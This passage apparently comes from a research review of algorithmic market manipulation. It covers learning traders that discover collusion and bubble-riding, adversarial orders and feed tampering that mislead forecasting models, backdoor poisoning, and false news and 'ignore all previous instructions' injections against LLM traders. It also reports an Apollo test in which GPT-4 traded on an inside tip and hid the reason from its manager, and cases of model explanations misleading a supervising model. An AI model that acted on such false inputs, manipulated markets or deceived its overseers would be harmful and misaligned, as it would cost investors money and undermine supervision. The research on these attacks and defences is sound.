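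The speculators have two problems with this plan. One is that each wants to sell before the others. Suppose two speculators hold 10 shares each at a peak price of 110, and each share sold lowers the price by 0.50. If they sell together, both get an average of 105 a share. If one sells first, it gets an average of 107.50 and the other gets 102.50. So a plan that suited both at the start no longer does once the bubble is large, a problem Dou calls time inconsistency.

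The other problem is that the speculators can't easily punish one who breaks the plan if no large bubble has formed, probably because there is then little profit to take away. Dou shows that equilibria with coordinated bubbles exist despite both problems.

The researchers then replaced the speculators with learning algorithms. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, calls ordinary Q-learning "reactive" because it adjusts to the outcomes of past actions. The researchers' algorithms use "coupled Q-learning", which adds a planning component to help them anticipate how events will develop. Planning matters because a purchase made to inflate a price becomes profitable only several steps later, after others have reacted to it. A reactive algorithm would have to find the whole sequence by chance while its rivals were also experimenting.

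In the simulations, the planning algorithms learned, without communicating, to inflate the price after good news and then unwind their positions. Goldstein (2026) describes the reversal as crash-like. Reactive Q-learning did not produce this pattern. The algorithms coordinate through what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. Under an ordinary price-trigger rule, each trader sticks to a profitable pattern until the price crosses a threshold. The trader treats the crossing as a sign that someone has deviated, and then trades aggressively. Goldstein says the manipulation needs something more complex.

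Dou reports that the algorithms settle on these strategies when feedback trading is strong. If few investors chase prices, the speculators have nobody to sell to at the top. The other ingredients suggest that the scheme could also fail if arbitrageurs had enough money to sell as soon as the price rose too far, or if there were many speculators, who would probably find it harder to resist selling early.

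Goldstein argues that such results should carry over to real markets, since algorithms, unlike human subjects, don't know whether they are in an experiment. But the results may still not carry over, because the researchers decided how strongly investors chase prices and how much arbitrageurs can trade, and real investors might stop chasing prices after enough losses.

The speculators' behaviour is partly predation and partly manipulation by Brunnermeier and Pedersen's test, because their profit depends on other people's purchases but their own trades trigger those purchases.

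### Tacit collusion

Dou, Goldstein and Ji are better known for finding, in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), that by trading less, learning algorithms with private information can earn more than they would under competition, with no agreement, communication or intent.

A simplified example shows why that is profitable. Two speculators know that a share priced at 100 is really worth 110. Each share they buy raises the price by 1, and they pay the final price for all their shares. If each maximizes its own profit given what the other buys, both buy 3.33 shares and make 11.1. If both buy only 2.5, they make 12.5 each. The price then stops at 105 instead of 106.67, so it reflects less of what they know.

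The simulated algorithms learned to trade less aggressively in two ways. When there was little random trading in the market, they used ordinary price-trigger rules. When there was a lot, a few unlucky losses lowered their estimate of the value of aggressive trading so far that they stopped trying it, a mistake Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity". At intermediate levels of random trading, neither mechanism produced collusion.

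Unlike predatory trading, tacit collusion doesn't require a forced seller or investors who chase prices. Colluding speculators trade in the direction of their information but too little, so the price moves towards the true value and stops short. A predator pushes the price further than the news or the forced sale would have moved it, then reverses its trades. Traders can protect themselves from a predator by hiding a large order or refusing to chase a rising price, but neither defence would make colluding speculators compete.

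Predatory trading and tacit collusion can also occur together. In Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, predators would earn more if they all kept selling until the distressed trader had finished, as a single predator does, but they can't collude tacitly because they don't observe each other's trades. The price triggers in the 2025 experiment suggest that learning algorithms might be able to collude by watching prices alone, although no trader in that experiment was forced to sell.

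## Tests on recorded data: small orders that mislead machine-learning models

The predators in the previous section exploited trades that other people were going to make. An attacker can also exploit a forecasting model, because it gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. With a copy of the model, or of a similar one, the attacker can search for inputs that make it forecast wrongly. Researchers have tested this on recorded data from real exchanges. Unlike the prices in the simulations, these prices are real, but they are fixed, so the traders in the data can't respond to the attack.

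### Adversarial perturbation

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to a model's input, chosen to make the model give a wrong output. Most research on it concerns pictures, where changes to the pixels that a person would hardly notice can make a model misidentify an object. The attacker's problem is to

choose δ to maximize L(f(x + δ), y), with size(δ) ≤ budget

where x is the original input, f is the model, y is the correct answer and δ is the change. The loss L is a number that rises as the prediction gets worse. Training a model means adjusting its internal weights to lower the loss. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to raise it.

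To do this she can use the gradient, which shows, for each number in the input, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss. The simplest method changes every number by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

δ = ε × sign(gradient of L with respect to x)

A model that copes well with ordinary noise can still fail when someone chooses the noise, because many tiny changes can add up to a large one. Suppose a model's score is the sum of 6,000 inputs, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by 0.1 in the harmful direction moves the score by 6. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only about 0.08.

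### What an attacker can change in an order book

*Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2021) describes how attacking a model differs when its input is an order book instead of an image. An attacker can make any pixel in an image lighter or darker at no cost, but in an order book she can only add orders for whole shares, at prices the exchange allows, and can't remove other people's orders. Her orders stay in the book, so each one also changes every later snapshot. Other traders may fill them, which costs her money.

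The order book is easier to attack in one respect, because the exchange sends everyone the same data, including the attacker's orders. She can therefore change the input to a victim's model without breaking into any system.

To find orders that would mislead the model, the researchers wrote a simple simulation of the order book. If the attacker adds 100 shares at $9.00, the simulation adds them to every later snapshot that includes that price, until a trade occurs there in the recorded data. It then treats the order as filled and removes it. Unlike commercial backtesting software, the simulation is differentiable, so the attacker can calculate how a small change to an order early in the minute would affect the forecast at the end.

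### Attacks on forecasts for three shares

Goldblum and colleagues used Nasdaq order books for Ford, General Electric and Nvidia, recorded every hundredth of a second during the first hour of trading in September and October 2019. For each share they trained models on 16 days and tested them on 4. They reduced each snapshot to one number:

size-weighted average = sum of (price × shares waiting) / total shares waiting

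The sums cover the ten best buy prices and the ten best sell prices. Each model receives one minute of these averages (6,000 numbers) and forecasts whether the average will rise, fall or stay about the same over the next ten seconds.

Nobody trades at this average price, and it can move in an unexpected direction. In the small book from the first section, it is $20.0065. The spoofer's order to buy 2,000 shares at $20.00 lowers it to $20.0043, even though the order makes the book look buy-heavy.

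The researchers attacked a linear model, a feedforward neural network and an LSTM, which processes a series in order and keeps a memory of earlier values. The attacker could place orders worth up to $100,000. For comparison, the researchers also placed random orders worth more than $2 million.

| Share and model | Accuracy | Change with random orders (points) | Change with chosen orders (points) | Average value of chosen orders | Chosen orders as share of book |
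|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, linear | 34.66% | −0.27 | −18.00 | $26,808 | 0.4% |
| Ford, feedforward | 36.56% | −3.44 | −29.34 | $24,055 | 0.4% |
| Ford, LSTM | 36.40% | −0.86 | −14.64 | $10,340 | under 0.1% |
| General Electric, linear | 36.41% | −1.38 | −16.88 | $34,513 | 0.6% |
| General Electric, feedforward | 36.87% | −3.22 | −27.00 | $23,853 | 0.4% |
| General Electric, LSTM | 35.65% | −2.64 | −15.06 | $12,580 | under 0.1% |
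| Nvidia, linear | 34.15% | +3.32 | −5.17 | $53,805 | 2.5% |
| Nvidia, feedforward | 35.69% | −1.30 | −8.09 | $49,556 | 2.4% |
| Nvidia, LSTM | 37.11% | −1.23 | −1.55 | $5,327 | under 0.1% |

Orders worth about $24,000, or roughly 2,700 shares, made four-fifths of the feedforward network's correct forecasts for Ford wrong. The attacker's average loss on orders that traded was less than $1, before fees.

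The models were weak to begin with, since random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Goldblum and colleagues point out that even profitable models usually beat random guessing by only a few percentage points. But a model this uncertain probably gives the three answers similar scores, so a small change in its input is enough to alter its forecast.

Nvidia was harder to attack because the attacker can't add a fraction of a share. Nvidia cost about $180 a share, compared with about $9 for Ford, and had about a fifth of Ford's trading volume, so adding shares changed the average in larger steps.

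The LSTM appears more robust than the feedforward network, but this seems to be because its gradients are less useful for computing an attack. When the researchers used orders computed on other models instead, the LSTM did worst of the three.

### One schedule of orders for any minute

The attacker in these tests had impossible advantages. She knew which forecast would be correct, saw how each minute ended before placing orders at its start, and had the victim's model. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge this and ran a second set of tests without these advantages.

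In these tests the attacker uses past data to compute one schedule of orders, which sets how many shares to add, when, and how many price levels from the best price. She chooses it to push a model towards a particular forecast in as many past minutes as possible, with a penalty for adding too many shares. She then uses the same schedule in minutes she has not seen, including against models she did not use to compute it. Researchers call such a schedule a *universal* perturbation, and they say an attack *transfers* if it works on a different model.

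The table shows the percentage of forecasts for Ford that the attacker's orders changed to the one she wanted. It counts only forecasts that were correct before the attack and differed from the one she wanted.

| Model under attack | Schedule computed on the linear model | Schedule computed on the feedforward network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Feedforward | 23.75% | 36.1% |
| LSTM | 31.2% | 40.5% |

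The added orders made up about 1% of the shares in the order book. In one comparison, removing the penalty on their size raised the number of changed forecasts from 123 to 157 out of 341, but the orders grew from 0.9% to 3.8% of the book.

Even the best result, 40.5% of the LSTM's eligible correct forecasts, would be only about 10% of all its forecasts if the correct ones were spread evenly over the three possible answers. The victim models also used the same kind of input as the attacker's own model and data on the same stock, both of which a real attacker would have to guess.

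The schedule produces a forecast of a fall by adding sell orders, then buy orders, then sell orders again. Goldblum and colleagues describe this as feigned downward momentum, but they also say that the models expect the average to return to its earlier level after a sharp move. The second explanation seems better, because the schedule ends with sell orders, which usually raise this average.

That forecast might be right in a live market. If the attacker cancelled her sell orders after the minute ended, the average would drop. The test counts the forecast as wrong because it takes the correct answer from the recording, which doesn't include her orders.

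### Tampering with the data feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) considers an attacker who changes the reported prices instead of placing orders. The attacker could be a dishonest broker, or a hacker who breaks into a broker's systems or intercepts the data on its way to a trading program. This avoids the risk of trading but requires committing a different crime first.

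The researchers trained three kinds of neural network: feedforward, convolutional (which looks for local patterns) and recurrent (which has a memory, like the LSTM). Each used 25 minutes of prices and volumes for a large American company, summarised as 17 numbers, to forecast whether the price would be higher or lower five minutes later. The forecasts were correct about two-thirds of the time.

For each share and each network, the researchers computed one perturbation that would make the network forecast a rise. They used 120 samples from three days in January 2018, then tested each one on the six weeks that followed. The perturbations changed prices by about 0.02%, or 3.6 cents for a group of shares averaging $141.

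Prices rose in exactly half of the test samples. With the perturbation, the networks forecast a rise in more than 92% of them, averaged over five shares. Random changes of the same size moved the proportion of forecast rises by no more than 2 percentage points. In a wider test on 15 shares, random changes flipped 16% to 18% of individual forecasts, but in both directions. The attack was least effective in the week of 2 February 2018, when the market fell sharply several times.

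The attack worked almost as well when the attacker didn't have the victim's model. Perturbations computed on one network made the other two forecast a rise in 93% to 95% of samples for IBM and Apple. But all three networks used the same training data and the same code for turning prices into the 17 numbers, which the researchers think explains the result. The finding suggests more risk for people who download the same open-source trading program than for firms that build their own.

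*Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate project, extended this kind of attack to a newer model that forecasts 20 days of prices from the previous 100. An attacker with full access to the model could double the upward slope of the forecast by changing each daily price by at most 2% of the share's median price. The average error rose only from 2.15 to 2.26, so a firm that monitored only the size of its errors would hardly notice. However, the attacker would have to alter past prices, which the victim could check against any other source.

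### How the model receives the book

An attacker may not need to compute anything. Many models receive the order book as a list of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices with orders waiting, along with the number of shares at each. *Towards Robust Representations of Limit Orders Books for Deep Learning Models* (Wu, Mahfouz and colleagues, 2021) shows that this format is fragile. Here is an invented list of sell orders before and after someone offers one share at $20.02, where nobody was selling.

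| Place in the list | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Best | $20.01, 500 shares | $20.01, 500 shares |
| Second | $20.03, 700 shares | $20.02, 1 share |
| Third | $20.05, 900 shares | $20.03, 700 shares |

The market has barely changed, but every entry after the best one has moved down a place. In the researchers' example, four one-share orders change the numbers in the list by a total of nearly 400.

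Wu and colleagues tested this on ten days of trading in five shares on the Helsinki exchange. They trained models on the original data, then added minimum-size orders at empty price levels in the test data, leaving the best prices unchanged. The orders followed the same rule everywhere, so placing them required no knowledge of the model.

DeepLOB, a large network designed for this list format, fell from 77.3% accuracy to 51.4% when the orders appeared on both sides of the book. An LSTM fell from 70.7% to 57.8%, and a linear model only from 53.0% to 49.4%. These models were much more accurate than those of Goldblum and colleagues, so the vulnerability isn't limited to weak models.

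Wu and colleagues remedied this by changing the data format. They gave the model the number of shares at every price near the middle of the book, including zeros for empty prices, so one extra share changes one number by one. In another version, each number is the total number of shares up to that price. The LSTM with these running totals was 77.5% accurate with or without the added orders. The new format made the model more accurate as well as more robust, but the researchers did not test it against orders chosen with the gradient.

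### From a wrong forecast to a profit

All of these tests measure forecasts. To make money, an attacker also needs the victim to trade on the wrong forecast, and must either take the other side of that trade or benefit from its effect on the price.

In *Adversarial trading*, Miot (2021) did measure profits, in a toy market with 40 investors and one market maker. The market maker shifts its prices depending on whether the order book contains more buy or sell orders. The attacker doesn't know this rule, so it trains its own model to forecast price moves from the book. It uses that model's gradient to find harmful changes to the book, then places one-lot orders to imitate them.

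The market maker's average profit fell to 67% of its normal level. But it also fell to 71% when another agent placed orders at random, so most of the damage did not depend on the attacker's calculations. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, while each investor's average loss shrank from about 4,000 to 2,000. Miot acknowledges that a profitable attacker would need more work. *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents* (2023) works toward one, using an attacker that is itself a trading agent trained by deep reinforcement learning.

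A live attack would also have to deal with market reactions to the added orders, which recorded data can't show. Some traders would buy in response to an added buy order and others would sell into it, and the victim's own trades would change the order book that its next forecast depends on. These effects could strengthen the attack or ruin it.

Speed is another difficulty. An attacker who computes the schedule in advance has nothing to calculate during the attack, but she still has to place the orders on time and trade before the victim's forecast changes. The tests line up the schedule with exactly the minute the model uses. A live model would probably forecast continuously, each time from a slightly later minute, so the schedule would line up only briefly. Nehemya and colleagues argue that such attacks suit only thinly traded shares, because a busy book can change completely before the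 attacker has finished. Goldblum and colleagues had the most trouble with Nvidia, the least heavily traded of their three shares, but their simulation does not test whether the attacker can finish before the book changes.

Firms may also combine several forecasts with news, the prices of related shares and limits on their positions, so one wrong forecast might not lead to a trade. None of the four studies from 2021 tests such a system.

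The studies answer some other objections. Goldblum and colleagues show that an attack can work without knowledge of the future or of the victim's exact model, and that its effect isn't just noise. They also account for orders that get filled, though only in a simplified way. They report an average cost, which is a poor guide to the rare occasion when a sudden price move fills most of the attacker's orders at once.

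### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also target the data a model learns from. Wang points out that spoofing may corrupt this data as a side effect, because fake orders end up in the records that firms use to train later algorithms.

A backdoor is a deliberate version of this. The attacker adds training examples in which a particular pattern, the trigger, precedes a particular outcome. The trained model forecasts normally until the trigger appears, then produces the attacker's chosen forecast. Backdoor attacks on forecasting models began with a method called BackTime in 2024. *BadTime* (2025) extended these attacks to long-range forecasts, and *Beyond Immediate Activation* (2026) lists financial analysis among the uses at risk.

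These attacks require the victim to train on data that the attacker has altered. That is plausible for someone who downloads a free dataset, but less so for a firm that records its data directly from an exchange. BadTime also requires the attacker to control every input variable. *TimeGuard* (2026), a paper on defences, calls this unrealistic because the variables usually come from different sources.

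An attacker could try to plant a trigger through her own orders, since the exchange would record them. But she would have to create both the pattern and the price move that follows it in the live market, often enough for a model to learn the connection, and pay for it each time.

Some attacks called poisoning do not affect training. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes a 2016 method by Alfeld and colleagues, tested on commodity prices, that works out the best changes for an attacker to make to past values. The attacker already knows the forecasting model, which is fixed, so the changes corrupt only its forecast.

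### Defences

One standard defence is adversarial training, in which the developer adds perturbed examples, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Nehemya and colleagues tried it with the exact perturbation the attacker would use. When perturbed examples made up 40% of the retraining data, the attack's success rate fell from over 90% to about 70%. But accuracy on normal data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%, which is a large loss because an accuracy of 50% is worthless here.

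Another defence is a second model that tries to detect perturbed inputs. Nehemya and colleagues built two, again training them on the attacker's own perturbation. One missed the attacks, and the other raised too many false alarms. Luszczynski got a similar result in 2025: detectors for two of his attacks were right only 52% and 56% of the time.

Comparing data from several brokers is much simpler and would expose a tampered feed, although Nehemya and colleagues note that it costs money and that untampered feeds also differ slightly. The comparison wouldn't help against an attacker who places orders, because those orders appear in everybody's data.

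A developer can also train a market maker against an adversary from the start. In Spooner and Savani's 2020 method, the adversary picks the market conditions in which the market maker does worst. Yang and Xu (2026), in *Robust Market Making with Hawkes Order Flow and Price Impact*, retested this method in a richer simulation, where orders arrive in bursts and trades move the price. They compared average results in the worst 10% of runs, and the 2020 method beat training under randomly chosen conditions in only 9 of 19 test markets.

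Yang and Xu's version beat random training in 18 of the 19. It gives the adversary more conditions to choose from, but it also gives the market maker an LSTM, which the other methods lack, so the LSTM's memory may explain much of its advantage. *Robust Market Making* (2025) studies similarly trained market makers that can also refuse to quote.

This training protects against bad market conditions but not against fake orders. Yang and Xu's adversary places no orders, and their market maker's only inputs are its own holdings and the time. Fake orders can't mislead the market maker directly because it doesn't use the order book, but it also can't benefit from any of the information there.

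Of the defences described here, only Wu and colleagues' change to the input format both improved accuracy on normal data and stopped the attack it was designed for. Wang suggests that exchanges could make spoofing rarer and less effective by using frequent call markets, which collect orders and match them at set intervals.

### Compared with an ordinary spoof

Goldblum and colleagues call spoof orders hand-made adversarial perturbations and say their method discovers spoofing automatically. Some of the orders it found were far from the best price, as spoof orders often are. But it discovered spoofing in a weaker sense than Byrd's profit-seeking agent did, because it was designed only to mislead a model.

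The two kinds of attack differ most in size. The spoofer in the first section posted an order four times as large as the queue it joined. If she had added only 1% to one of two equal queues, the imbalance would have risen to 0.005, too small for any trader to act on. A perturbation of about that size relative to the whole book was enough to mislead some of the models for Ford. Surveillance for large cancelled orders could easily miss it.

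A spoofer doesn't need to know anything about a particular model, because so many traders act on the imbalance between buy and sell orders. A perturbation, by contrast, exploits the errors of one model or several similar ones. If the victim retrains the model or changes its inputs, the attacker may have to start again, and may not be able to tell that her orders have stopped working.

Some small orders may still influence traders whose models have no such errors. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) uses cryptocurrency data to estimate how adding an order of a given size, at a given distance from the best price, changes the expected price move. It finds that even orders away from the best price can affect prices in the short run. An attacker could use such estimates to choose the cheapest order that has an effect, without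 targeting any particular model.

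## Tests with false news and language-model traders

The attacks in the previous section changed the numbers a model reads. Many trading programs also read news and social media, which an attacker can influence without placing an order or breaking into a data feed. Some of the newest programs are built on language models, which can also write text and were trained on material that includes descriptions of market manipulation.

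### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 p.m. in New York on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Twitter account of the Associated Press, a news agency, to post a false report that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Obama was injured. Share indexes lost about 1% within minutes, and Reuters put the fall in the value of the S&P 500 at $136.5 billion, according to KQED. The market recovered almost as fast once the agency and the White House denied the report.

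The algorithms' contribution to the fall is uncertain. The Wall Street Journal reported that programs scanning news feeds had treated the tweet as true, according to Scientific American's *Twitter Twaddle and the Psychology of Crying (Screaming) Wolf*. Many financial analysts also blamed high-frequency traders, but the University at Buffalo (2015) notes that nobody knows for sure what caused the fall. Its speed doesn't resolve the question, because people can sell within seconds of reading a tweet, and programs that follow price trends will then sell without processing any news.

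### Altered tweets and invented news

Controlled tests can isolate the effect of a text. *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars* (2022) attacked models that forecast share prices from tweets. The attacker quotes a genuine tweet with a small change. In one example, the mining company BHP had announced that it would separate some of its assets, with details "expected to be filled in on Tuesday". Replacing "filled" with "exercised" turned the model's forecast from positive to negative. The new word conveys no bad news, so this attack, like the small orders in the previous section, exploits an error in the model.

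An ordinary lie may be enough to mislead a trader built on a large language model, which receives market data and news as text and replies with an order. The American broker Robinhood now lets customers connect such agents to their accounts.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, instructed a trader built on GPT-4o-mini to follow price trends in 15 American stocks. They added one invented item to the day's news and checked whether the trader changed its action or the number of shares. Invented news changed 62% of decisions in 3,750 runs. Planted instructions, such as an order to ignore all previous instructions, changed only 14% in 3,000 runs. With nothing added, the decision never changed in 150 runs. Two of the invented items, the overnight arrest of the company's chief executive and the resignation of a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision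 for every stock in every run.

The trader's task was to act on news, and the planted instructions conflicted with that task. *Track or Follow?* (2026) found the same pattern in a system of several agents. Planted facts and press releases got shares onto the system's list of trading signals, but a hidden instruction failed in all 173 attempts. The study also found no sign that the system's reading of genuine news helped it predict returns.

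When Wang and Saxena removed the named source or the word "BREAKING" from the arrest story, its success rate fell from 100% to zero. They conclude that the trader responds more to signs of credibility than to the claim itself, though they ran each wording only five times, on a single share. A sensible human reader would also give less weight to a story without a source, but a human can check whether a named source really said it, and this trader could not.

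In most of these tests, the invented item was labelled as adversarial, which might have warned the model. The researchers therefore repeated 12 of the strongest attacks on three shares, first with the label and then without it, presenting the item as an ordinary headline at the top of the news.

| Model | Decisions changed, labelled | Decisions changed, unlabelled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 34% | 60% |
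| GPT-4.1-mini | 70% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 67% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 46% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 looked immune only because of the label. GPT-5, which reasons at length before answering, changed 45% of its decisions in a separate test of five labelled attacks. Wang and Saxena did not test the newest models.

### Losses and defences

An attacker who controls the direction of a trader's trades may not make it lose money, because the result depends on how prices move. Wang and Saxena ran their trader for two months on recorded prices for six stocks, with $10,000 of its own money and $10,000 of credit. Daily false good news left it $1,309 richer on average than it would have been without the news, mostly because one of the stocks, Micron, rose strongly. Daily reports of an arrest cost it $309 on average.

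The attacker earned nothing in this test. To profit, she would have to trade before the victims, and there would have to be enough of them to move the price. Each false item triggered about $16,000 of orders, so a thousand identical traders would place $16 million of orders in the same direction at about the same time. Nobody knows how many such traders read the same feeds, and recorded prices can't show how their orders would affect the market.

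Other tests did find losses. Wang and Saxena report that Rizvani and colleagues inserted invisible text and look-alike characters into one day's headlines, which lowered a simulated trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. *TradeTrap* (2025) fed false news to two trading agents. One agent's Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, fell from 4.34 to 3.20. The other's return stayed close to normal, but the paper attributes this to the agent's built-in constraints rather than any ability to resist misinformation.

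Using several models can reduce the effect of false news, depending on how they are arranged. In one of Wang and Saxena's set-ups, three analyst models assessed each share separately, another model combined their reports, and a trader model acted on the summary. False news changed 9% of this system's decisions, compared with 75% for a single trader in the same test. When three analysts debated the news instead, the rate was 74%, because the debate produced an apparent consensus around the false story. Placing the false story among 240 ordinary headlines made no difference.

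The 9% may have a hidden drawback. The researchers checked that the system traded as usual on ordinary news, but a system that ignores a false report of an arrest might also ignore a true one, since the two can look identical from the text alone. Waiting for a second, independent source would probably have exposed the 2013 tweet, even though it came from a trusted account, but traders who react to news are competing to be early. Capping how much one unconfirmed report can change a position has less of a downside, and it limits the damage even if nobody detects the lie.

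### Traders told only to trade

A language model can also be used to deceive other traders. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, Byrd trained a reinforcement learner that chooses two numbers about every 30 seconds. The first sets how many shares to buy or sell, and the second sets the mood of a social media post, from extremely negative to extremely positive. A small language model, Llama 3.2, writes the post. Another program in the market reads the posts and trades on their mood. The learner's reward is the percentage change in the value of its portfolio, and it is given no information about what the second number does.

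Byrd replayed five days of Nasdaq orders for nine securities through a simulated exchange, with 180 runs in which the learner could post and 180 in which it could not. The learner's average profit was $803 with posts and $533 without. Byrd concludes that it learned to manipulate the program that read the posts. However, the 50% gain could be chance, because profits varied so much that it is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the runs are independent. The program that read the posts also lost only about $2.45 more on average when the learner could post, so most of the extra profit came from elsewhere.

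The language model in that experiment only wrote what the learner asked for. In *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), the language models Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did the trading themselves, in a simulated order book, for 1,680 sessions of 12 decisions each. Their task was either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to make a market, and half of the prompts included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

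A search of the orders with automatic rules found no spoofing or layering, but it did find trades in which the model was both buyer and seller. With no controls on its orders, Sonnet traded with itself in 10 of 30 market-making sessions without the reminder and in 2 of 30 with it. Haiku did so in 3 of 240. These trades look like wash trading, in which a trader buys from itself to fake activity, but they happened when a new quote crossed an old one that the model had left in the book.

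These results are only weak evidence that language models won't spoof. An automated search in the same simulator found spoofing schedules that none of the rules detected. Those schedules lost money overall, so the models may have had little to gain from spoofing. The models also had little chance to learn by trial and error in 12 decisions, whereas Byrd's spoofing agent trained for 10 simulated days.

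Language models do exploit weaknesses unprompted in some other simulated markets. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026), sellers in an online marketplace showed an intention to exploit flaws in its reputation system, at rates of 16% and 23% for two of the five flaws tested. Evidence that they coordinate is mixed. Some researchers have found collusion among language models that set prices, but the sellers in *Agent Bazaar* (2026) undercut each other until they were selling below cost. *Machine Spirits* (2026), which studied 15 language models in simulated asset markets, is closer to securities trading. Agents that made money there could make prices more volatile, which is harmful but is not in itself manipulation.

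### Traders told to manipulate

Nandi and colleagues also asked Sonnet 5.5 to design order schedules that would profit from the market's reaction without triggering the rules. It refused in all 240 rounds, saying the task called for spoofing that evades surveillance, and offered to help with detection instead. The researchers tried only one prompt. The refusal also gives limited protection, because a simple random search will find such schedules.

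*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) varied the goal given to the trader. Prices in the simulation follow a fixed path, so the trader can't manipulate them, but it can break rules such as those on short selling and position size. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable and Kimi K3 all submitted a larger share of invalid orders when told to maximize profit than when told to seek good returns within the rules. Telling them to avoid detection had no consistent effect. The models faced different price paths under each instruction, which may explain part of the difference.

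### Recognising market abuse

A language model that knows the word "spoofing" may still fail to recognise the practice in a list of orders. Luo and colleagues gave four models 900 labelled records from synthetic trading data and asked whether each record was part of a manipulative pattern. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and combine the proportion of alarms that were correct with the proportion of manipulative records the model caught. Churning means repeatedly buying and selling the same holdings.

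| Pattern | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Fable | Kimi K3 | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 80.6 | 75.9 | 83.5 | 74.9 | 100.0 |
| Wash trading | 66.7 | 69.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 81.3 |
| Churning | 66.4 | 65.2 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 88.0 |
| Marking the close | 52.5 | 58.5 | 67.7 | 70.5 | 100.0 |
| Pump-and-dump | 36.6 | 43.5 | 45.5 | 71.4 | 76.8 |
| All patterns | 60.6 | 62.4 | 70.0 | 70.9 | 89.2 |

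Logistic regression, a simple statistical method, beat every language model, but it was trained on 900 labelled examples while the language models were given none. Its perfect score on spoofing suggests that the invented cases follow an easy formula. The language models also relied on hints in the account names. The scores above are for records with neutral names, and the models scored 8 to 18 points higher when the names in the same records revealed the traders' roles.

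### What a stated reason is worth

Byrd's spoofing agent learned by trial and error that fake orders are profitable. A language model's training text already includes descriptions of spoofing, which could lead it to spoof sooner or to refuse, as Sonnet did. A language model can also write down reasons for an order, whereas the policy of Byrd's agent consists of numbers. Those reasons look like a record of the model's motive, but they may not be what caused the order.

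The best-known example is a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. GPT-4 played a stock trader under pressure to perform and was given an inside tip about a merger. It traded on the tip even though management disapproved of insider trading, then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager.

The newer tests differ too much from Apollo's to show whether models have become more honest, but models' explanations can still be wrong. Luo and colleagues describe an order by DeepSeek V4 Pro in a market where prices may move at most 10% a day. The model wrote that the share had risen 15.4%, then tried to sell at that price and claimed its order complied with every rule. This looks more like a mistake than a lie, since the explanation includes the 15.4% rise that makes the order invalid.

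Such explanations can also mislead a supervisor. Luo and colleagues asked Claude Fable to check 128 invalid orders. It approved 8 when it saw only the rules, the account and the order, and 19 when it also saw the trader's explanation. Adding an instruction to check each rule cut the 19 to 2. The explanations had no clear effect on the other three models they tested.

A researcher can test what caused an order by changing one thing in the model's situation and running it again. If GPT-4 no longer buys the share once the tip is removed, the tip caused the purchase, whatever GPT-4 told its manager. This doesn't settle whether a court would accept a model's stated reasons as proof of intent. For a suspected spoof, the researcher can change how the market reacts to displayed orders. Nandi and colleagues switched that reaction off in some sessions and found no detectable difference in how often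 either model traded with itself or how much it traded as a market maker. That suggests the models weren't exploiting the reaction, though they may never have noticed it in only 12 decisions.

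## Court and enforcement cases: manipulative programs and traders who baited programs

Courts and regulators can seldom rerun a trading decision to find out what caused it, so they usually have to infer the cause from order records, messages and testimony, often years later. In some cases people built programs to manipulate a market, and in others people exploited someone else's program.

### Coscia's decoy orders

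Michael Coscia, the futures trader in the animation mentioned in the first section, commissioned two programs and used them for about ten weeks from August 2011. The Seventh Circuit's appeal judgment, *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), describes one cycle in copper futures. Prices are in the exchange's units, where the smallest step is 5.

| Stage | Small order | Large orders on the other side |
|---|---|---|
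| Selling | Sell 5 contracts at 32755, above the market price | Buy orders at 32740, then 32745, then 32750 |
| Buying back | Buy 5 contracts at 32750 | Sell orders for 184 contracts, at 32770 and then 32765 |

Coscia sold his five contracts while the large buy orders were in the market, then bought five back one price step lower while the large sell orders were in the market. Each cycle took about two-thirds of a second. He repeated it tens of thousands of times, placed more than 450,000 large orders and made $1.4 million, or about $3 for each large order.

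The prosecution had to prove that Coscia intended to cancel the large orders when he placed them. He argued that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders anyway. The stronger evidence was therefore the contrast between his large and small orders, and between his orders and other traders'.

| | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Filled on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
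| Filled on the Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | About 52% of his small orders |
| In the market for more than one second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

A compliance director at the Intercontinental Exchange testified that traders normally place orders of roughly one size and cancel them at one rate. Coscia was the only trader he had looked at in that period who canceled large and small orders at completely different rates.

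Jeremiah Park, who designed the programs, also told the jury that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market, which Park took to mean getting a reaction from other algorithms. The programs cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually a matter of milliseconds, or as soon as a large order was partly filled or the small order was completely filled. The small orders had no similar protection against being filled.

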